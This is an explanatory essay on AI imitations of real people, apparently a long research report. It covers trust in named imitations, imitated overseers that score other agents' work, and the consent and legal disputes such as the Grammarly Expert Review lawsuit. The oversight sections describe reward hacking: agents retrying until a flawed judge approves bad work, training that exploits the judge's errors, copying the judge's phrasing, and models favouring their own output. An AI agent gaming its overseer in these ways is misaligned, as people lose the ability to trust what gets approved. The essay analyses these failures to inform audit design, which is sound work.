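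A panel can still be useful as a source of ideas. *More Is Not More* split 20 personas into four groups and found that roughly three-quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group appeared in no other group. A client can judge an objection on its merits regardless of who raised it, so errors the personas share do less damage when she collects objections than when she counts votes.

### Does a familiar name raise trust?

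Leong predicts that people will be skeptical of imitations because the imitations disagree so widely with one another, but will be less critical of advice from a general AI trained to be wise.

People seem to rate an imitation lower when they recognize it. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked the company's employees to tell its answers from the executive's. The employees identified the AI's answers 59% of the time. They found answers less helpful when they believed the AI had written them, even when the executive had. In a second study, a general audience saw chief executives' public statements and imitations of them, and the label "AI" also lowered ratings. SciTechDaily reports a similar effect for ordinary messages at work, where 83% of employees saw a supervisor who used little AI as sincere, compared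 with 40% to 52% for one who used a lot.

These findings support Leong only in part. The employees often failed to spot the imitation, and people who mistake an imitation for the executive give it the executive's credibility. The studies also compared AI with a real person, whereas his prediction compares two kinds of AI.

People can be less careful when they check an AI's work if the AI has a name. Researchers led by Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals a document with several errors in it. They told some that a person had written it, some that an AI tool had, and some that an AI "employee" with a name had. Those who thought the named employee had written it found fewer errors and took less responsibility for the result, according to Fortune (2026). The experiment didn't test the name of an admired expert, which could well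 have a stronger effect.

General AI advisers, the other side of Leong's comparison, already get a good deal of trust. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated AI advisers more persuasive than human ones (5.3 against 4.4), even when the advisers were only sometimes helpful. They rated the two about equally reliable. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert.

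None of these experiments conclusively answers the question. A direct test would give people the same advice, some of it wrong, from either an imitation of an expert they know or a general "wise" AI. It would then count how often they followed the wrong advice. It should also vary whether people see one imitation or several, because Leong's prediction depends on people seeing imitations disagree. Harvard's students can bring several professors' avatars into one group chat, but people who pay for the Tony Robbins imitation get only that one.

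The people most at risk may be those who already trust the person being imitated. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that even the phrase "digital twin" encourages misplaced trust, since engineers use it for models that mirror a physical system precisely. Annoni and colleagues are particularly concerned about grieving families, patients and people looking for psychological support. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who gave an imitation her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away. He has good reasons to trust his mother, but he can't easily tell when the imitation's advice differs from hers unless he asks her.

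## What goes wrong when an imitated person oversees other models?

A client who gets bad advice from a simulated adviser can read it and decide to ignore it. An imitated overseer approves, scores or rejects another AI system's work in place of the person, and usually nobody reads what it approves, because the overseer is there to save people from having to. In Gwern's proposal, for example, an imitation of a programmer reviews what her ten AI agents write, so any mistake it makes can go straight into the software.

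### From approvals to a score

To build the overseer, the programmer first has to judge some of the agents' work herself. She can approve or reject single pieces of code, or look at two versions and pick the better one. The builder then puts her decisions into a language model's prompt and asks what she would decide about a new piece, or uses them to train a reward model, which gives every output a score. If her decisions are comparisons, the standard method assumes that

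probability that she prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices she made.

An agent can write sixteen versions and keep the one that scores highest. The builder can also train the agent on these scores, which changes its weights so that it produces whatever scores well.

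AI companies normally train one reward model on many people's judgments, which works badly when those people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model gives both replies about the same score, which suits neither user. A personal reward model scores the replies differently for each user.

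One person can't supply many judgments, because each one requires reading and comparing two responses. A new user will have given only a handful, as *PerSPL* (2026) points out. In one test in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), the model had 50 comparisons from each new user to learn from. Builders compensate by also using other people's preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, sorts users' preferences into clusters and relies on those when it knows little about someone. This should work well for people with common tastes. But if a programmer has unusual standards, which may be why somebody wanted to imitate her, the overseer is likely to apply the standards of people who resemble her instead of her own.

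### Simulated juries

The idea of modeling each judge separately is older than today's chatbots. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) applied it to deciding which online comments are toxic. They had 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier learns one answer for each comment, in practice the majority's.

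Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment. The model used the comment's text, facts about the rater such as gender and politics, and what it had learned about how that rater differed from similar people. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury of twelve, for example by giving six seats to women, or to Black raters when a comment is about race. The system fills the seats at random with raters who fit, predicts their scores, repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the verdict of the median jury. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

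The model missed a rater's real score by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities missed by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from information about the individual. This is much better than most digital twins do, even though most raters had supplied only about 20 ratings. But those ratings were on exactly the task the model had to predict, whereas the digital twins had to predict answers on new subjects. Some of the gain may also come simply from correcting for how harsh each rater is. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which that correction alone made a classifier far more accurate.

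The choice of jurors affects the decisions. When sixteen content moderators designed juries for an imaginary platform, their juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the new model.

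An error of 0.61 is still large when a single point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Averaging reduces the error, and the predicted average for a group of ten raters was off by only 0.27. Using the median jury also protects against a few badly modeled jurors. It protects much less against errors that affect most jurors, which can happen because one model predicts them all. A panel of simulated advisers can share mistakes in the same way.

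### Asking a model to judge as someone else

A builder with no time for training can describe the person to a language model and ask which of two answers that person would prefer. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared such guesses with the real people's choices. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time about which AI reply someone preferred and 63.5% of the time about survey answers, where a coin toss would get 50%. Human judges given the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4, getting 63.3% right on a sample of 300 survey questions compared with its 62.3%. The descriptions probably contained too little information for anyone to judge well, so a newer model might not do much better.

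A short description of a person can even make the imitation worse. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were. With no description of the rater, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding a demographic description moved them toward the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. Four women rated an angry comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one put it in the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. A Llama model told to judge as a woman gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% and gave almost no probability to the upper half of the scale. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite research showing that a rater's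 own past ratings predict new ones better than demographic labels do.

Scientists' judgments follow the same pattern. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings from 6,749 scientists of research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and telling a model to judge as a scientist barely helped. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the most advanced models and agreed with the scientists about as much as human peer reviewers agree with one another. This is good evidence for training an overseer on actual judgments instead of a description, but the model learned from all the scientists together, so it isn't evidence about imitating one of them.

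Scores for individuals are lower and harder to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to people's questions. Both answers in each pair were good in general, but only one met the asker's particular needs. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94% of the time on its best category. It had no information about the person, so the score mostly reflects how often one person's needs match what people want in general. Human raters also found the wrong answers somewhat less helpful overall (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 or more for the right ones), which would have made the choice easier.

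When Ma and colleagues added the person's past questions to the input, accuracy fell. It recovered when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the person probably wanted. Reward models built for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, though the test put them at a disadvantage because it had only one question per person and they normally learn from several.

### Why 95% agreement can be a poor result

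Suppose a builder does far better than any of this. The programmer would approve 10% of what her agents write. Her imitation accepts 95% of the work she would approve and only 5% of the work she would reject. Out of 1,000 pieces of work:

| | Imitation accepts | Imitation rejects |
|---|---|---|
| She would approve (100) | 95 | 5 |
| She would reject (900) | 45 | 855 |

The imitation agrees with her on 950 pieces out of 1,000, or 95%. But it accepts 140 pieces, and she would have rejected 45 of those, so 32% of its approvals are wrong. In general, if she would approve a share *p* of the work, and the imitation accepts a share *t* of the good work and *f* of the bad, then

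share of approvals that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. If the agents move to harder problems and she would approve only 1% of their work, then 84% of the imitation's approvals are wrong, even though the imitation tells good work from bad as well as it did before.

High agreement means even less when nearly all the answers are the same. An overseer that rejected everything would agree with this programmer 90% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether models' legal analyses contained certain steps of reasoning, and gave identical answers 97% of the time. But the steps were almost always there, so the three would have agreed nearly as often by chance. The study's three model judges agreed with one another much more than the people did on how comprehensive the analyses were, yet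 each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's consensus (0.16 to 0.33). A builder who checks an imitated overseer against another model could therefore easily be reassured without good reason.

The programmer's imitation becomes dangerous when its approval is final, but it would still be very useful if she read the 140 pieces it accepted. She would have 86% less to read and would lose only five good pieces.

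It becomes more dangerous if the agents can keep trying. Each bad piece of work has a 5% chance of acceptance, so with 100 independent bad attempts the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance of getting bad work approved. This assumes the attempts are independent, but an agent that resubmits the same idea with small changes will tend to get the same verdict each time. Even so, an agent can get bad work through without being deceptive if it tries something else after each rejection and stops when the imitation approves it.

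### Training against the imitation

When a model retries, it finds the imitation's mistakes by luck. Selection and training favor outputs with high scores, and an output can score high because it is good or because the imitation overrated it.

A simple model shows roughly how large the problem can be. Suppose each output's score is its real quality plus an error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance. An agent writes 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.5 standard deviations of real quality above the mean. Half of that is error, so the chosen version is really about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, while a perfect judge would have found one 2.5 better.

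That is disappointing but harmless, since the agent's work has still improved. Serious failures occur when the overseer overrates a few kinds of output by much more than any real difference in quality. A light search will rarely turn up these outputs, but a heavy one will, and they will then be the only ones selected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same point about reward models. A reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people have made, and training can still push the agent toward the outputs the model overrates most. These tend to be repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

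*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model in training learned to keep apologizing, and the training collapsed. Selection and rewriting can also exploit a judge, without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves using a model's verdicts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that on 47 contract-analysis cases, the pass rate was 68.1% for a clean baseline and 100% under exploitation, and that outputs copied the judge's phrasing.

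These failures get worse as optimization gets stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this finding to 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grew predictably with more optimization. Retraining the reward model on new human judgments slows this, but each round helps less than the last.

None of these experiments used an imitation of one person. There are two reasons to expect such an imitation to do worse. It has learned from far fewer judgments, so it will probably be badly wrong about more kinds of output. It also usually stays the same while the agent changes. The real programmer would notice within days that all her agents had started apologizing and would stop being impressed, but a fixed imitation would keep giving each apology the same bonus.

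Test accuracy is also a poor guide to which overseer will work well in practice. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their accuracy on the benchmark, then by the quality of the answers they produced when used for selection or training. The rank correlation was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, where 1 would mean identical order. Ma and colleagues count this as a success because earlier benchmarks had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14. But six models is a very small sample, and a correlation of 0.37 is weak enough that the most accurate overseer could still produce the worst agent. It would be safer for a builder to train an agent a little, then ask the real person whether she likes its new work.

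### New kinds of work, and a taste for its own

A change of task, like training, can move an agent's work away from what the person has judged. Suppose the programmer approved and rejected several hundred changes to web pages, and her agents are now rewriting the system that takes payments. She would slow down and read the payment code line by line. The imitation will still score the code, but it may reward tidy names and good comments, because those went with her approval before, and miss that a customer can be charged twice.

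Nobody seems to have measured how fast an imitated overseer's accuracy falls as the work changes. The nearest evidence is discouraging: models fine-tuned on people's answers from one set of studies could barely predict how individuals would differ in new studies. A separate problem is that when work is too hard for the programmer, even a perfect imitation of her would approve the same subtle mistakes she would. HCH is one attempt to address this by giving the person copies of herself to help.

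Models also tend to favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more advanced ones were not less biased toward their own output, and could be more biased.

Fine-tuning on someone's judgments might weaken the bias in an imitation. But digital twins keep many of their base model's usual answers, and an imitated overseer could well keep its base model's preferences too. If the agents and the imitation share a base model, the imitation may approve the agents' code partly because it resembles what the imitation would have written. Using a different base model for the overseer should help somewhat, though models from different companies share many errors. A builder can test for the bias by collecting agent-written and human-written versions of the same code. If the programmer picks the agent's version 40%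 of the time and her imitation picks it 70% of the time, the imitation is not applying her standards.

### Checking a random sample

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposed a remedy he calls counterfactual oversight. The overseer decides every case. A random draw that the overseer can't predict then sends a small share of the cases to the real person. Her decisions on those cases are added to the training data, and the process continues for as long as the system is in use.

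Usually, a builder collects examples and trains the model before releasing it into a world that may look different from the examples. Under counterfactual oversight, any case could turn out to be a training case, so the cases the overseer trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases it handles. An overseer that does well in training must therefore also be doing well on the other cases. The programmer's payment code would turn up in her sample soon after the agents started writing it. Christiano thinks the full scheme is more than most systems need, but is valuable because it shows that there is a very robust solution that needs fairly few resources.

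But the guarantee concerns performance over many cases, so it doesn't protect against a single disastrous one. If the programmer checks 1% of decisions, she will miss about 99 mistakes of a given kind for each one she sees. That is acceptable when the mistake is a badly named variable, but not when an agent deletes the customer database. Checking afterwards is suitable for decisions whose mistakes can be undone, but she needs to approve other decisions in advance.

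She should also give her verdict before seeing the imitation's. An imitation with her name on it could make her less careful, much as the named AI "employee" made reviewers less careful in the BCG experiment. If she tends to go along with the imitation's verdict, the checks will measure her willingness to agree with it.

One way to save her time is to send her only the cases the imitation is unsure about. Leong suggests looking for such cases when collecting training data, and her answers to them would probably improve the model most. Dong and colleagues tried the idea by asking models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100 and treating answers rated above 80 as confident. GPT-4's confident answers were right about 90% of the time on people's preferences between AI replies and about 80% of the time on survey questions. But it was confident in only 120 of 991 cases about replies and 480 of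 3,015 survey questions, so the other 84% to 88% would have gone back to a person. GPT-3.5's confident answers to the survey questions were right slightly less often than its other answers.

Newer models may do better, since the twins that Park and colleagues built on Claude Opus 5.5 gave fairly accurate probabilities for their answers. But referring only the uncertain cases to the programmer misses the imitation's confident mistakes, and training a model against the imitation tends to produce those. The programmer also needs to review a random sample of the confident decisions.

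### How many checks are enough?

Suppose she checks *n* random decisions and agrees with every one. At 95% confidence, the imitation's true rate of disagreement with her is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If she finds no disagreements in 300 checks, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One disagreement in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, she would need 3,000 checks without a disagreement. At two minutes each, 300 checks take ten hours and 3,000 take 100 hours.

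The bound applies only to the set of decisions she sampled from, so she should draw her 300 from the imitation's approvals, since wrong approvals cause the harm. In the earlier example, the imitation accepts 14% of the work, so 300 random decisions would include only about 42 approvals. Even if all 42 were correct, up to about 7% of its approvals could still be wrong.

A builder can also spoil the test by repeating it. Suppose he adjusts the imitation after each disagreement and tests again, going through twenty versions that all have a true disagreement rate of 1%. The chance that at least one version gets through a fresh set of 300 cases without a disagreement is about 63%, and he will keep that one. The bound holds only for a version chosen before the test, so the final version needs a new sample.

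Perfect agreement may also be impossible, because the programmer won't always judge the same case the same way. She should judge some cases twice, a few weeks apart and without looking at her earlier answers, to measure how often this happens. If she reverses herself in 5% of cases, a handful of disagreements in 300 may not indicate a flaw in the imitation.

She can also detect changes in her standards by judging some old cases again. If she reverses 5% of her decisions from last month and 20% of those from last year, the older ones no longer represent her, and an imitation that still matches them reflects her past views, much as the imitation of Daniel Dennett reflected his. She can then drop those decisions from the training data or give them less weight. The imitation also needs a new audit whenever its base model changes or the agents receive more training or start a different kind of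 work, because the old sample contains no cases like the new ones.

Even an up-to-date sample can miss rare cases. If one approval in a thousand concerns the payment system, 300 random checks have a 74% chance of including no payment approvals. She would have to sample the payment code separately or keep reviewing all of it herself.

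## Whose consent does an imitation need?

A programmer who builds an overseer from her own judgments can switch it off whenever she likes. Most people with a long public record don't have that control, because someone else can imitate them without asking or telling them. In August 2025 the owner of the writing assistant Grammarly did this to hundreds of writers, and one of them sued.

### Grammarly's unwitting experts

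Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, added a tool called Expert Review to its $12-a-month paid plan. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) describes how it worked. When a user submitted a draft, the tool displayed a message that it was finding experts to review it, then another that it was "applying ideas from" several real people. Short comments then appeared beside the text, each under an expert's name. Those attributed to Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, included "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert and a button that inserted sample text into the draft.

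The experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the journalist Kara Swisher and the former Federal Trade Commissioner Julie Brill. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) adds Steven Pinker and several lesser-known academics. Some of the experts were dead, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist author bell hooks. Angwin says the company never contacted her, and that she found out from a newsletter by Casey Newton, another of its experts.

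Newton (2026), in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, describes trying the tool on a colleague's report of a protest. Under the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it suggested opening with sensory details such as chalk dust in the air. Under Swisher's name, it proposed a digression, though the real Swisher, who often gives Newton advice, is blunt. Angwin (2026), in *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, describes worse advice, which could lose a reporter her job if she took it. For a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' data to Facebook, the tool suggested, in Angwin's name, replacing the first sentence with a story about a patient called Laura, who didn't exist.

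The advice was so unlike the people because published articles, as Fenlon (2026) points out in *First Grammarly cloned me without permission*, show the finished text and not the editing that produced it. Fenlon, an editor at PC Gamer, was another of the experts. A model can read everything an editor has published and still have no example of the editor's work on somebody else's draft.

The company first responded by letting experts opt out by email. But users couldn't choose their reviewer and there was no public list of names, so writers who wanted to know whether to opt out had to keep submitting drafts to see if their own names appeared. Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly* notes that the dead couldn't opt out. On March 11, 2026, Superhuman announced it was disabling the tool, and Angwin filed her suit the same day. The chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra,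 apologized, but told Times Higher Education that the announcement came before the filing, that hardly anyone had used the tool, and that the legal claims were "without merit".

### The claims and the defense

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness or identity. In the US it comes mostly from state law. New York requires written consent to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade. California has a similar statute, which also covers names used in products, and its courts have created a broader rule that protects a person's identity.

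Angwin brought one claim under each of these three laws, for herself and for everyone in the US whose name the tool used without consent. A fourth claim, unjust enrichment, is a fallback that would make the company give up what it earned from the names even if the other claims fail. She also wants damages and an order against further use. She makes no copyright claim. The case is about the use of names, and even a license to all her articles wouldn't have given the company the right to sell advice as hers.

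Mehrotra argues that the tool attributed ideas to people and didn't impersonate them. In *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent*, Wilkins reports his argument that a company can't credit someone without using their name. That is a fair point where the tool cited Carreyrou's book for a technique the book uses, as any writing teacher might. But Angwin never recommended inventing a patient, so the tool had nothing to credit her for. New York's law also doesn't require impersonation, only that the name be used in trade without written consent. On a support page, after a few hundred words of other text, Newton found a disclaimer that the experts hadn't endorsed the tool and weren't affiliated with the company. The disclaimer may help the company show that it didn't mean to deceive anyone, but it doesn't substitute for consent.

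Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor and leading expert on this right, thinks Angwin probably has a strong case. In *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* (2026), Rothman writes that Angwin could also have sued for false endorsement under federal trademark law or for defamation under state law, among other claims.

Two legal questions could still cause Angwin trouble. The first is whether the law covers this kind of use. New York's law generally doesn't cover references to people in news, commentary, satire and creative work, according to *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026), and the company could argue that naming the inspiration for a piece of advice is just as informational. That argument seems weak for a feature of a paid product, but the limits of the exception aren't precise. The second is which state's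 law applies. Schneider, a lawyer, writes that most courts use the law of the state where the person imitated lives. Angwin wants California law to apply nationwide because the company built the tool there. If the judge disagrees, it will be much harder to run a single case for all the experts.

Judge John Koeltl of the federal court in Manhattan has the case. In June 2026, Law360's page tracking it, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed the complaint but no ruling or settlement.

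### Judgment without a name

If Superhuman brought the tool back with the same prompts and changed only the label, from "Julia Angwin" to "investigative editor", the advice would resemble hers just as closely, but most of her case would no longer apply.

California's judge-made rule can protect people even when an imitation doesn't name them. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. A federal appeals court held that the robot was not a "likeness" of the show's hostess, Vanna White, under California's statute. But it let her pursue a claim under the broader judge-made rule, because viewers would almost certainly know the robot represented her. Schneider therefore warns companies that copying someone's writing style or editorial perspective is risky even without the name, if the public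 would unmistakably connect it with that person.

This right protects a distinctive voice better than judgment. Readers might recognize Swisher from a few insults, but nobody would recognize an editor from a model's habit of cutting second paragraphs, or an investor from the deals it turns down, if the model didn't carry their name. So a builder who copies only an adviser's judgment, which is mainly what clients pay for, faces the least risk from this right.

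Musicians may test how far the law protects people from imitation. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, whose AI generates songs. Isbell and several other musicians accuse the company of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them. But a singer's sound is easier to recognize than a columnist's opinions, so even a victory might not help writers much.

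California also has a defense for "transformative" uses, which add significant creative elements of their own. Schneider cites the 2001 case that set the standard, in which the defense failed for an artist who sold T-shirts with conventional charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. The builder of an imitation could argue that it transforms the person because it produces new sentences. That argument looks weak for a simulated adviser, because customers pay for the person's own views and the seller promises that it hasn't changed them.

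### Laws written for digital replicas

Legislators have responded to AI mainly by protecting faces and voices. The best-known American proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas. It was still a bill when Rothman wrote in April 2026, and she notes that it covers only a "voice or visual likeness" and so might not apply to Angwin's claim. Rothman treats Angwin as a supporter of the bill, but Angwin calls such proposals too narrow for the same reason in an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026). She mentions that another bill, the SAFE Act, would protect names, but only those of student athletes. In *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, the Authors Guild backs the NO FAKES Act and wants Congress to add authors' names to it.

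In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader right through an amendment to its copyright act. It would protect everyone, famous or not, against realistic digital imitations of features such as their face and voice, until 50 years after their death. This proposal was also aimed at deepfakes rather than text.

| Law | Status | Text sold under the person's name | Text that doesn't name the person |
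|---|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law §§ 50–51 | In force | Covered, in advertising or trade | Probably not covered |
| California Civil Code § 3344 | In force | Covered, in products or advertising | Probably not covered |
| California's judge-made rule | In force | Covered | Possibly, if the public can tell who it is |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Passed in 2024 | Covered in advertising | Probably not covered |
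| NO FAKES Act (US) | Bill, as of April 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Danish amendment | Proposed in 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |

The older laws therefore protect people copied by text-only imitations more than the newer proposals would. Rothman thinks the NO FAKES Act could leave them worse off. As drafted, it lets other people authorize replicas of someone without adequate safeguards to ensure that the person knowingly agreed to the specific use, and it might displace state laws that protect people better. In her view, virtually every state already has some form of the right, and lawmakers should find out what it can do before they add to it.

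### Copyright in the training material

Copyright protects the words someone wrote, but not their name, opinions or way of reasoning, so the output of an imitation that gives Angwin's views in new sentences generally doesn't infringe her copyright. The stronger objection is to the training, which involves copying her articles.

American courts haven't settled whether that copying is fair use, the exception to copyright that permits some unlicensed uses. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Fair use is still in dispute in the New York litigation against OpenAI. Law360's *More Amicus Briefs Flood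 NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case* reports that writers' groups, law professors and politicians have filed briefs on both sides.

Imitations of one author may be harder to defend as fair use than general models, because a model fine-tuned on one novelist's complete works competes with that novelist rather than with novelists as a group. Courts that decide on fair use consider whether the copy harms the market for the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer readers' preference for their fine-tuned models as evidence on that point.

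Copyright is also an awkward source of consent because the person imitated may not own it. Scholars often sign their articles over to a journal, and in the US an employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their jobs. A publisher could therefore license a philosopher's books for an imitation he objects to, or he could agree to an imitation but have no right to license the books for it.

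### Access, objection and erasure

European data protection law comes closer to covering a person's judgment, because it can apply even when the product doesn't use their name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, including things they have published and opinions they have expressed. A company that collects someone's writings to model how they think is processing personal data, even if it never tells its customers whom the model imitates.

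However, the company doesn't always need consent, because it can instead rely on its "legitimate interests" if the person's interests don't outweigh them. But the person then has rights against the company. The right of access lets a European scholar who suspects an imitation ask the company what data it holds about them and what it uses the data for. Angwin, by contrast, is in New York and hopes to obtain the list of experts through her lawsuit. The right to object lets the scholar require the company to stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the objection succeeds, the scholar can also have the data erased under the right to erasure.

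It may be hard to erase what a model has learned from a document, even if the document itself is easy to erase. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, decided that whether a trained model contains personal data depends on the model. Some developers argue that trained models never do, because they contain only numbers. The board gave as a clear counterexample a model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. The same seems to apply to an adapter fine-tuned on a person's emails to mimic their decisions. The board also accepted that regulators may order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

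The GDPR also has large gaps. It doesn't apply to the dead, or to someone who builds an imitation of a friend purely for private use, and EU countries must make exceptions for journalism, art and scholarship where free expression requires them. California's privacy law gives residents rights to see and delete their data, but it excludes publicly available information, which includes nearly everything a builder would want for an imitation of a columnist.

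### What a person would be agreeing to

A person can't sensibly consent to being imitated without knowing how the imitation will be used. Khosrowshahi might be happy for Uber's teams to rehearse on Dara AI but refuse to let it approve budgets. A 2024 California law already applies this idea to actors. A contract clause that lets a producer replace an actor's work with a digital replica can be void if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The law covers voices and visual likenesses, but imitations in text need the same rule. An agreement should say whether the imitation may advise, score or decide, on what subjects and for whom.

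A person who has read a description of the uses still doesn't know what the imitation will write. After Grammarly withdrew its tool, GPTZero invited Fenlon to become an expert in a similar one. He would define some of his editing principles, then review sample outputs to make sure they sounded like him. That is far better than what Grammarly did, and it captures how he edits instead of guessing at it from published work. But if he read thirty samples and approved them all, almost 10% of the tool's comments could still be ones he would reject. He would need a continuing right to inspect real conversations, which the users might not want him to have.

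The philosopher John Kaag found a stricter arrangement with a company called Rebind. He spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden*, and Rebind uses his recorded words verbatim in conversations with readers. Rebind can use a remark in the wrong context, but it can't attribute to him an opinion he never expressed. But it also can't answer questions he didn't discuss, and answering those was the reason for wanting an imitation.

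The agreement also has to cover changes to the imitation. When a builder moves the same persona to a new base model, the answers change although the person has said nothing new. GPTZero's templates, for example, ran on GPT-4.1, and someone who approved samples from that model hasn't approved its successor's. The person can also change while the imitation stays the same, as with Dennett's views on machines. An expiry date deals with both problems. After a year, say, the imitation stops unless the person has looked at its recent answers and renewed the agreement.

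### Leaving after the training is done

Under the GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. How much withdrawal can achieve depends on how the builder made the imitation.

To remove someone whose persona is in a prompt or a searchable archive, the builder deletes some text. If the persona is in a separate adapter, the builder deletes a small file. Removal is harder when a model is trained on many people's words together. Leong's panel of wise advisers, for instance, would use a shared model trained on everyone's words, with an adapter then added for each person. Deleting one person's adapter would still leave traces of that person in the shared weights, and so in the remaining advisers. The only sure way to remove those traces is to retrain the shared model without that person's words. "Unlearning" methods take less computation, but they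 are approximate, and it is hard to prove that they have worked. Once a builder has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

If a company has trained its agents on the verdicts of a programmer's imitation, deleting the imitation doesn't remove her standards from the agents' weights. She should know this before she agrees to be imitated, because a promise to delete "the model" would cover only the imitation, not the agents trained on its verdicts.

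### Payment

GPTZero offered Fenlon a single payment of $2,000. He wrote that helping to make his profession obsolete was surely worth more than a month's rent. The retail analyst Greg Buzek charges $30 a month for an imitation of himself, so six subscribers would bring him slightly more than $2,000 in a year. A flat fee is easy to administer and may be fair for an expert few people consult. If the expert is popular, the company gets all of the gains, and the imitation may take work from the real person for years.

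*Sloppelgängers* recounts that Nilay Patel, a journalist whose name Grammarly had used, asked Mehrotra three times in an interview what the company should pay him for using it, and that Mehrotra talked about attribution instead. The Authors Guild argues that unlicensed models also remove authors' bargaining power, since a company that can already produce the imitation has little reason to buy it. The Guild had hoped that AI editions of books would earn writers income, but then Amazon launched a feature that lets readers ask questions about a book.

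Payment can also distort the imitation, as Leong fears. For example, a share of the revenue would give an adviser a reason to make the imitation pleasant to talk to. Paying advisers for the hours they spend answering questions and correcting mistakes avoids most of this problem.

### Other people in the record

A person's messages also contain information about other people. The 12 people whom Shi and colleagues imitated in IMPersona could consent to the use of their own messages, but the friends who had written to them might never have expected anyone to train a model on their conversations. If a friend once mentioned an illness, the imitation may reveal it to someone else.

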